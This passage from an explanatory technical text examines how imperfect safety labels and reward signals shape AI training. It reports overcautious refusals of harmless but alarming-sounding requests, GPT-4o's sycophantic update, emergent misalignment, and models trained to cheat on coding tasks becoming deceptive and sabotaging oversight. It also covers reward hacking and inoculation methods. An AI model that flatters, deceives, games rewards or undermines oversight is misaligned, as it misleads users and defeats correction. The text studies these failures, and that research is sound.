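These labels are 94% accurate. If a developer trains the chatbot on them until it stops using slurs, the top row empties, and the measured share of undesirable comments falls from 12% to zero. The effect on real harm depends on what replaces those comments. If the chatbot drops them and writes more of everything else, the harmful share falls from 10% to about 2.3%, but the 40 harmless comments disappear too. If it instead keeps insulting people without using slurs, the 80 harmful comments move to the bottom row, and the harmful share stays at 10%.

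The second outcome is more likely if the agent gains something from the harm and can easily drop the sign. It resembles the switch from one harm to another in the three-act example, except that it can happen even when labellers apply the labelling rule correctly.

### Detoxified language models

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from attempts to stop language models from producing toxic text, roughly text rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. The other three used a classifier or a second language model, trained on labelled comments, to steer the output or to pick the least toxic of ten attempts.

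The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in "White-Aligned English" and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose more on tweets in African American English, and the gap grew as the steering got stronger. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on these tweets as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was nearly 400 times as high.

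Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, and their judgments showed that all the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels in two ways. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic, which is an ordinary labelling mistake. But many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in comments correctly labelled toxic. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity even if every label is correct. Better instructions for the labellers wouldn't remove this proxy, because it arises when the classifier is fitted to the labels.

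In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues checked how well automatic toxicity scores matched human judgement. They trained a language model on web pages filtered with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. They also screened the model's output with a second classifier. They then had models continue each toxic prompt 25 times. By Perspective's scores, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the prompts, and the model with both filters did so for 8%.

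Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic overall, so removing the sign had removed much of the harm. After strong filtering, however, most of the outputs that still scored very high were false alarms, as we would expect once real toxicity has become rare. The model with the strictest training filter used the word "gay" in about 30% of its outputs that scored above 0.5. Welbl and colleagues doubted that people would judge the model less toxic if its score fell further.

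The filters also made the model worse in ways the toxicity score didn't measure. With the strictest filter, the model predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Before filtering, it predicted texts about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it was worse on the texts about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, its predictions worsened most for texts about Hispanic Americans, which it had predicted best before filtering.

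Even a standard measure of quality can miss such damage. Researchers often judge a language model by its loss, the average negative log-probability that it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

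A large rise in loss is good evidence that a filter does damage, but a small rise doesn't show that the filter is fair. If a biased filter accepted only 1% of texts about female actors, the loss on a 100-token text about one of them would rise by at most 0.046. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the pages least likely to be toxic. Yet the biased filter would make texts about female actors almost 100 times rarer if they were a small part of the output to begin with.

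### Later measurements

Classifiers have changed a great deal since 2021, but both kinds of error persisted when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, in 2024 (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The table compares the results on two of their four datasets. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit hate speech, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus concentrates on stereotypes and other implicit forms.

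| Service | False alarms, explicit | Misses, explicit | False alarms, implicit | Misses, implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

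Every service missed more hate speech when it was implicit, with the average miss rate rising from about 17% to 40%. The services also often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate, and they wrongly flagged replies to hate speech, as well as slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. In a set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385.

A different threshold would fix some of these errors. In Civil Comments, Perspective scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 97% of the time, so a lower threshold could have caught many of the hateful texts it missed while wrongly flagging few more harmless ones. On the implicit texts it did so only 74% of the time, and no threshold would make it reliable there. The providers may have improved their services since the audit, and some of the reference labels are probably disputable.

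Hartmann and colleagues tested classifiers but didn't train any model on the classifiers' outputs. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) comes closer to training because it examines reward models, which it finds are also biased against African American English. Training a language model on these biased scores would tend to discourage it from using the dialect, but we can't tell from the scores alone how strong that effect would be.

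### Refusals that depend on how a request sounds

For a long time, OpenAI trained its chatbots to refuse dangerous requests based on the user's apparent intent, and the models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the request that sounds like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that asks outright how to set off the charge.

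Here the sign is suspicious wording in the request, and the harm is dangerous detail in the answer. A dual-use request, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, may sound innocent and still lead to a dangerous answer, while the agent refuses a harmless question that sounds alarming. Making the rule stricter or looser reduces one error but increases the other. For example, refusing every question about virology would prevent some dangerous answers but also turn away students.

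OpenAI's remedy, safe-completion training, applies the label to the answer instead of the request. Reward models score each answer for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's written policy, 0 if it is a severe violation, and somewhere in between for borderline cases. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. With invented scores, four answers to a dual-use request might compare like this:

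| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The safety score works like a reward modifier that lowers the reward more for worse violations. It also avoids one weakness of Carmel and Katz's multiplier, which can't make a harmful action earn less than doing nothing. Here the model can almost always find a safe answer that earns a decent reward.

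OpenAI changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model should still refuse if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal model that differed only in its safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. It was also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. It did slightly worse than the refusal model on malicious requests about illegal activity, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less serious.

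They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of the answers that violated the policy, 42.7% of o3's could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 is more capable and differs from o3 in many ways, so its training on safe completions may explain only part of the improvement.

Most of the safety figures come from an automatic grader that applied the same OpenAI content policy that guided the training. They are therefore better evidence that the model learned the policy than that the policy identifies harm. The human ratings are more independent because the reviewers didn't see the policy. They compared the two experimental models on 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in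 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. The number of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third.

The new labels seem to have made the model much more helpful and probably somewhat safer. They are still proxies, because the graders and reviewers judge an answer by reading it and don't observe what anyone does with it. Someone might piece together a dangerous procedure from several answers that each look harmless. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that judges safety by the output, but its own method still keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and is meant to make the refusals more constructive.

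### Users' approval as a sign of quality

A proxy can also stand for good behaviour. Users usually approve of good answers, but they may also approve of a harmful answer because it flatters them, or be disappointed by an honest one. Training on their approval therefore risks making the agent more flattering and less honest.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

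In the second account, OpenAI named other causes. The update included fresher training data and changes to the use of memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

A simple calculation shows how a small change in the balance of rewards can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 1.0. If the users' signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer earns more as long as

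$$0.7(1-w) + 0.6w > 0.5(1-w) + 1.0w$$

This holds for any $w$ below one third. At a weight of 30%, training favours the honest answer, and at 35% it favours the flattering one. We don't know whether GPT-4o's behaviour changed at a sharp threshold like this. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it isn't clear how much the user ratings contributed.

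The checks before release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. But if people approve of flattery, a flattering model will do better on a test of approval. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the measurements look good.

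### How wrongly approved behaviour spreads

In language models, a missed harm can also change behaviour in situations unrelated to the label. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training on examples of insecure code, began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied the effect at OpenAI. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields and tested it with 44 questions, counting answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, they asked a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance for quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank. To find out how much bad data was needed, they mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions,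 always with 6,000 examples in total:

| Training data | Share of incorrect examples at which wider misalignment appeared |
| --- | --- |
| Health advice with subtle errors | 25% |
| Insecure code | 75% (mild) |

The researchers warn that even less bad data could corrupt a model, because much smaller shares have done so in other work. They also found a change inside the model at only 5% incorrect data, when its answers to the 44 questions still looked normal. But they had generated the bad answers to be wrong on purpose, so a dataset in which 25% of the labels are honest mistakes might have a weaker effect.

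The effect also occurred in reinforcement learning, which is closer to reward modification. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so it's surprising that rewards could produce such a broad change. They suggest that the training strengthens something already present in the model.

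Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, from the text it is first trained on. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, and those characters also behave badly in other ways. To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

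Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The web documents most closely connected with these features included many stories about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, Aurora shouldn't spread a missed harm in this way, because it learns only from network data and has no human characters to imitate.

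Results from real programming tasks are less dramatic but more relevant to faulty verifiers. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on such tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. It didn't become misaligned on the 44 questions, so a developer who used only those questions would have missed the change.

The damage may be easy to repair, or at least to hide. In the model trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misaligned answers, but in a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't quite returned to their original level after the repair. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking found a larger gap, with safety training that worked in chat but not in agentic tasks, where the model carries out work instead of just answering questions. Good behaviour in chat can also be a proxy, so a developer who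 tests only chat may conclude too early that the repair has worked.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Developers can't always get better labels, so some researchers try to limit what a model learns from bad ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name, in which the developer adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. If a dataset contains programs that pass their tests by cheating, for example, the developer asks for code that works only on the given tests. After training, the developer removes this request.

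The method is meant to let the model learn to cheat when asked without becoming more inclined to cheat otherwise. In four settings, Wichers and colleagues found that it reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the skills the training was meant to teach. Prompts that had produced the behaviour more strongly before training also worked better as inoculations. The method leaves the labels unchanged, but to write the prompt, the developer has to know what kind of behaviour the labels wrongly approve. This seriously limits its use with proxy labels, since nobody may have noticed the harm they miss.

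The bigger concern is that the behaviour may remain but appear only when something in the prompt triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an instruction in every example telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Models trained this way had looked much better in the standard tests, but the inoculated model still gave misaligned answers under some other instructions, including harmless ones.

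*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the training instructions and found that every later instruction containing a similar cue increased misalignment. Even instructions that negated the original one often had this effect, although its size varied a lot between training runs. A developer who told the model not to behave in the inoculated way could therefore increase misalignment.

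*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a more general objection by Riché and Warncke. If every training example has the same prompt, any trait the model learns, wanted or unwanted, may come to depend on that prompt. Some of inoculation's apparent success might then reflect only the difference between the training and test prompts. The paper's method leaked much less of the unwanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, but a variant that kept more of the desired traits lost part of this advantage.

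A newer, "stratified" form of inoculation also reduces the problem without solving it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested models with six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Stratified inoculation produced less of the trait than ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. Some of the trait still appeared, and in the three setups that involved harmful advice, it appeared most under prompts with the same structure as the training prompt. Inoculation seems useful when developers know that their labels mark a particular bad behaviour as desirable, but the absence of that behaviour under ordinary prompts isn't enough to show that inoculation worked.

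### Measuring success with the training label

Carmel and Katz measure success by the undesirable ratio, which covers only the top row of the table at the start of this section, so it can't reveal a proxy failure. In the chatbot example, the ratio falls to zero whether the real harm falls by more than three quarters or not at all.

The same problem affects the comparison with VIPER. The modified agents had the lowest ratio, but they were also the only ones trained to avoid the behaviour the ratio measures. VIPER's tree copies the original agent, so there was little reason to expect it to do well by this measure. The comparison shows that the penalty changed the behaviour it targeted, but the result would have been the same if that behaviour had been a poor proxy for harm.

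The reward is a better check because the environment calculates it without using the tree. It held steady or rose in two of the three case studies and barely fell in the third. In Aurora and Traffic Control, it also tended to be higher at the harsher settings, so the result doesn't depend on picking one favourable modifier. This is evidence that the labels did little damage to performance as the original rewards measure it.

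The evidence is only partly independent, though. The labelled behaviour already lowered the reward, so the gain from fewer needless cuts could hide the loss from some false alarms, such as penalties for sensible cuts when a queue is building up. On the 200-packet link from the first Aurora example, an extra 50 milliseconds of latency lowers the reward by 50 points, about as much as the largest possible single cut does. An agent that made fewer needless cuts but let some queues grow could therefore end up with the same average reward. Engineers who follow Carmel and Katz's advice to choose the modifier with the best reward make the reward an even less independent check, because they have used it to select the agent.

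The reward also doesn't measure some harms, such as the harm to other senders when Aurora takes too much of a shared link. A penalty for cutting the sending rate might make this harm worse, especially if the tree sometimes penalises cuts that would have made room for others. The undesirable ratio would fall because the agent made fewer cuts, and the agent's reward could rise because it sent more data, while the other senders lost bandwidth.

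## Finding and correcting label errors

Correcting a label takes information that the label doesn't contain, such as a second person's verdict or a record of what happened later. The source of that information determines which errors can be fixed. For example, a second verdict from someone with the same blind spot adds almost nothing.

### Estimating how reliable each labeller is

Majority voting treats all labellers as equally reliable. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) described a way to estimate each labeller's reliability together with the true labels. Their model gives each labeller a separate false-alarm rate and miss rate, and assumes that labellers err independently. Fitting starts with rough guesses at the true labels, such as the majority votes, and measures how often each labeller departs from them. It then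 recalculates the guesses, giving more weight to labellers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

This works without any known answers because agreement rates carry information about error rates. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla label the same actions, and each makes both kinds of error equally often. Ann agrees with Ben on 68% of the actions and with Carla on 68%, while Ben and Carla agree on only 58%. If two labellers err independently at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

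$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

The left side is 0.36 for both of Ann's pairings and 0.16 for Ben and Carla. Therefore

$$(1-2e_{\text{Ann}})^2 = \frac{0.36 \times 0.36}{0.16} = 0.81$$

If Ann is right more often than not, her error rate is 5%. The same calculation gives 30% for each of the others.

When Ann calls an action undesirable and the other two labellers call it desirable, a majority vote labels it desirable. But if half of all actions are undesirable, Ann has about a 78% chance of being right. If only a tenth are undesirable, her chance is about 28%, so one good labeller may not be enough to establish a rare harm.

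The method can give badly wrong estimates if labellers share their mistakes. Suppose Ben and Carla are still wrong 30% of the time, but always about the same actions. They now agree with each other every time and with Ann 68% of the time, so the formula gives them an error rate of zero and Ann one of 32%, even though Ann is the most accurate of the three. Panels of AI judges may be especially prone to this problem, since the nine judges in Gupta and Joshi's review provided only about two votes' worth of information.

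### Reviewing disagreements between the tree and the labels

A quicker check is to fit a tree classifier on part of the data, run it on the rest, and re-examine every pair where its prediction differs from the label. If a tree matches 99.5% of Aurora's 22,000 labels, only about 110 pairs need re-examining, which takes less than an hour at 30 seconds each. Saunders and colleagues' 20 minutes of corrections in Road Runner suggest that such a small effort can be worthwhile.

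Listing the labels that disagree with the tree finds scattered mistakes, which a tree with large leaves mostly ignores, but not consistent ones. In the earlier example of an unusual traffic pattern, 1,920 of 2,500 labels were wrong, so the tree would learn the wrong verdict and the list would contain the 580 *correct* labels. Automatically changing labels to match the tree would make all 2,500 wrong. The list would also include rare exceptions, such as a turn away from the apple that saves the snake from a wall.

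Some training methods automate a similar check for neural networks. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that these methods rely on networks learning regular patterns before they memorise odd examples. In co-teaching, for instance, two networks train together, and each passes the other the examples it fits easily. A consistent labelling mistake is a regular pattern, so it would probably pass this filter too.

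### Reading the tree

Experts can catch consistent errors by inspecting the tree, because each rule it has learned is visible as a path. For example, one path in the top three levels of Carmel and Katz's Traffic Control tree labels an action undesirable if the east-to-west lane is empty, the north-to-south lane has cars in at least one segment, and the agent doesn't give north–south traffic a green light. Taken literally, this rule would penalise an agent for clearing a jammed left-turn lane while a single car waited to drive south. An expert could spot this error and either change the path's label or add a condition about the other lanes.

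An expert who reads only three levels of the tree can't tell whether deeper questions already handle this case. A tree five questions deep, about the depth Carmel and Katz found manageable, has at most 32 paths, whereas the full Traffic Control tree is 10 questions deep and has 256. The full tree is much easier to read than the 3,139-node tree that VIPER produced for the same task, but checking every path would still take a lot of patience. The deep paths also handle unusual situations, which the labeller may have understood least.

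An expert can also notice what is missing from a tree. Someone who knows that latency matters may see that no question in the Aurora tree is about it. Carmel and Katz suggest that a domain expert could fine-tune the thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, but they describe no corrections to a tree in their case studies, so we don't know how many errors an expert would find. A good test would be to plant known errors in a tree and count how many the expert catches.

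### Auditing a training set

Inspection can't say how many errors remain, but a random sample can. Haroon and Fleming use one to limit the share of unsafe trajectories in a training set. Their method gives every logged trajectory a safety score, learned from comparisons of short clips, and keeps the trajectories above a threshold. The score may be poor, so they audit the result:

1. The program draws 200 trajectories at random from the whole log, and a labeller marks whether each one exceeded its safety budget.
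2. It starts with the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of trajectories by score, and counts the unsafe ones among the audited trajectories above it.
3. It calculates how likely such a low count would be if more than 25% of the selection were really unsafe. If the probability is 10% or less, the threshold passes.
4. It then tries looser thresholds in turn, stops at the first failure, and uses the last one that passed. If even the strictest fails, the procedure refuses to certify anything.

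The strictest selection should contain about 30 of the 200 audited trajectories. For a large log, a binomial calculation shows that the selection passes if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. The table gives the chance of passing for different true shares of unsafe trajectories.

| True share of unsafe trajectories in the selection | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 52% |
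| 25% | 10% |
| 30% | 3% |

The audit often rejects selections that are within the limit. Haroon and Fleming's procedure certified only 4 of 15 tasks at the 25% limit. When it rejects a selection, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The procedure guarantees that at most 10% of audits will certify a selection that breaks the limit. Haroon and Fleming checked this by repeating the audit 2,000 times in each of many settings, and the highest rate they found was 7.8%. But the 10% is a share of all audits, including those where the procedure refuses to certify. In the Ant task, it issued a certificate in under 1% of audits, and every one of those certificates was wrong. A certificate is therefore much less reliable on a task where the procedure nearly always refuses. Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting the estimated certification rate with the certificate. If the procedure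 certifies 80% of the time, at most 12.5% of its certificates are wrong, but if it certifies 20% of the time, up to half could be.

The guarantee covers the data, not the policy trained on it. In the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. On 3 of 20 tasks, even imitating only safe trajectories produced a policy that went over budget. Certified selections still helped another learning method, CDT, which stayed within budget in all 36 runs on selections from four tasks. When CDT trained on all the data, it exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks.

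The audit labels must also be correct. In these experiments, they came from the benchmark's cost function. If a human auditor overlooked half of all unsafe episodes, a selection that was 30% unsafe would appear 15% unsafe and pass the audit about 50% of the time instead of 3%.

Engineers could audit a reward modifier's labels more simply by asking an independent expert to judge a random sample again. If the expert found no errors in 200 of Aurora's labelled pairs, the engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the labels were wrong. More than 300 labels could still be wrong, and all of them could concern the same situation.

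### Correcting the reward for known error rates

During training, a program can compensate for label errors without identifying the wrong labels, provided the error rate is known. This method corrects the reward, whereas inoculation prompting changes only the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, and Cai and colleagues adapted it to language models.

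Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and let $v$ be the verifier's verdict, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. With $a$ for the false-alarm rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $J = 1-a-m$ as before, the average verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = m + J\,r$$

To recover $r$ on average, the program subtracts $m$ from the verdict and divides by $J$:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{v-m}{J}$$

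With 20% false alarms and 10% misses, $J$ is 0.7. An approval then earns 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29, and a rejection earns −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14.

| True quality | Chance of approval | Average uncorrected reward | Average corrected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 |
| Bad | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 |

The correction matters most when the agent also earns a task reward. In the earlier case, a harmful action earns 3 points more than a good one before a penalty of 10. If the classifier wrongly flags 40% of good actions and misses 40% of harmful ones, $J$ is 0.2 and the average penalty is only 2 points larger for the harmful action than for the good one, so the agent prefers the harmful action. The corrected version subtracts 30 points for a flag and adds 20 for no flag. The average penalty is then 10 for harmful actions and zero for good ones,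 so the agent prefers the good action.

The simple correction has no effect on a language model trained with GRPO, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, which cancels any shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards without this standardisation. The uncorrected runs presumably kept it, so some of the difference in results could come from removing the standardisation rather than from the correction.

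They also propose a second correction, which needs only the false-alarm rate $a$, the share of good outputs that are rejected. It gives approved outputs a weight of $a$ and rejected ones a weight of $a-1$, so good outputs have an average weight of zero and bad ones an average of $-J$. To estimate $a$, the program sends a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier. For example, a checker might approve 600 answers and reject 400, and the second verifier might overturn 30 of 100 sampled rejections. If the second verifier makes no mistakes, about 120 of the rejected answers were correct. If all 600 approvals were also right, the false-alarm rate is 120/720, or about 17%.

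With a real rule-based checker, this correction seems to give a small but genuine gain. It raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. Accepting the second verifier's decisions without the correction gave worse results than the plain checker for three of the four models. When the models had eight attempts at each problem, two of the four did slightly worse with the corrected training than with the plain checker.

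### Where reward correction fails

Reward correction becomes impractical as $J$ approaches zero, and at zero it is undefined because the formula divides by $J$. If both error rates are 45%, $J$ is 0.1, so the corrected reward is 5.5 for an approval and −4.5 for a rejection, although the true reward is always 0 or 1. The corrected rewards still average to the true reward, but estimating that average takes many more samples. The bound that Wang and colleagues prove on the number of samples grows with $1/J^2$, which is about 2 when $J$ is 0.7 and 100 when $J$ is 0.1. Small mistakes in the estimated error rates also distort the corrected rewards more when $J$ is small.

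The method also assumes that all bad outputs have the same chance of approval. In the earlier coding-model example, the verifier approved 95% of cheating programs and 92% of correct ones. After correction, correct programs earn 1.00 on average, crashing ones −0.12 and cheating ones 1.04. Cheating programs still earn the most because the correction only shifts and scales the rewards, so the kind of behaviour the verifier approves most often keeps the highest average reward.

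Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on the output. Their checker approved 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without correction, training lowered the model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. With correction, training raised it to 31% to 32%. This result is encouraging, but the checker still approved correct answers more often than wrong ones in every format.

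In practice, developers also have to estimate the error rates. To do this, Wang and colleagues collect repeated rewards for the same state-action pair and treat the most common one as true. Correcting rewards with these estimates raised average scores on five Atari games by about 80% or more at two levels of artificial noise, although at the higher level the corrected agent did worse than the uncorrected one in two of the games. The method can't work on a fitted tree, because the tree gives the same verdict every time, so the estimated error rate would be zero whatever the true rate.

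*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) uses a neural network to learn the likely reward from similar situations, so it doesn't need repeated observations of the same situation. Its methods achieved the best return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings. But they assume that the error depends only on the true reward, so they would also learn the wrong reward from a classifier that is consistently wrong about one kind of situation. Gupta and Joshi find that researchers have tested most remedies for verifier errors against only one kind of error.

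### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Correcting a reward that is wrong about particular behaviour requires information about that behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a program that keeps a hand-written reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it. The program trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates past human decisions. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better. The program then updates the correction and trains again.

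The correction minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{-}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is high when the corrected reward ranks pairs differently from the person.
- $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ penalises any correction to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly.
- $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ covers the pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, and penalises any correction to the *better* trajectory.

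Suppose the original reward gives one trajectory 10 points and another 8, but the person prefers the second. The program could raise the second trajectory's reward by 3 points or lower the first's by 3. The last term favours lowering the reward, because reward hacking usually comes from rewards that are too high.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a fleet of self-driving cars was rewarded for the average speed on a motorway, and the cars learned to block the slip road so that nobody else could join. The others concerned pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small gardening game. Policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or beat those from every alternative method on all four tasks, usually with fewer comparisons, and also beat the reference policy. However, each average comes from only three runs, and the comparisons came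 from the true reward, not from people. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

For a reward modifier, this method looks better suited to misses than to false alarms. A missed harm has too high a reward, which the last term is designed to correct. A false alarm gives a good action too low a reward, and the last term initially discourages raising it. The program reduces the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ over time, so it can still make the correction later. However, the correction also requires the good action to appear in a comparison, and an agent that has learned to avoid the penalty may rarely take that action.

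Inverse reward design, from a 2017 paper of that name by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, needs no new comparisons. It treats the stated reward $\tilde{r}$ as evidence about the intended reward $r^*$. The method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{the return under } r^* \text{ of an agent trained on } \tilde{r}\big)$$

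Here $\beta$ expresses how careful the designer was, and the return is what the agent earns in those environments. Suppose a designer has only grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later comes across lava. Any reward value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in the original environment, so the stated reward is no evidence that lava is safe, and a cautious robot goes around it.

The same reasoning applies to labels. A tree's "desirable" classification is unreliable in a situation unlike any in the log, and a cautious program could request a new label there. But inverse reward design assumes the stated reward worked well in the original setting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this isn't true of their four tasks, where the reward led to bad behaviour from the start.

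### Checking the trained agent

After training, engineers can measure outcomes that the labels didn't take into account. For Aurora, they could measure how much bandwidth other senders get, and for the traffic lights, how long pedestrians wait. These measurements can reveal a wrong standard that all the labellers share, which none of the earlier checks can do reliably. Engineers should not also use them to choose the modifier, or they will tend to select an agent that happens to score well on them. This check is limited to harms that somebody has thought to measure.

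They can also judge the new agent's behaviour directly. Haroon and Fleming, who also audited the data, ran the policies and recorded whether each episode went over budget. They estimated the chance of going over budget at 22.4% for policies trained on the selected data and 62.7% for policies trained on everything. They describe this as the stronger statement about a single policy. But the test requires running the agent, which may be dangerous outside a simulator, and it has to be repeated for each new agent.

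Fresh labels on the new agent's behaviour are much better at finding false alarms than misses. In the earlier calculation, the classifier had 1% error rates and only 0.1% of the agent's million steps were harmful, so 91% of the flagged steps were false alarms. A sample of 200 flagged steps would contain about 180 of them, making the problem obvious. The 989,020 unflagged steps contained only 10 misses, or about one in 100,000, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

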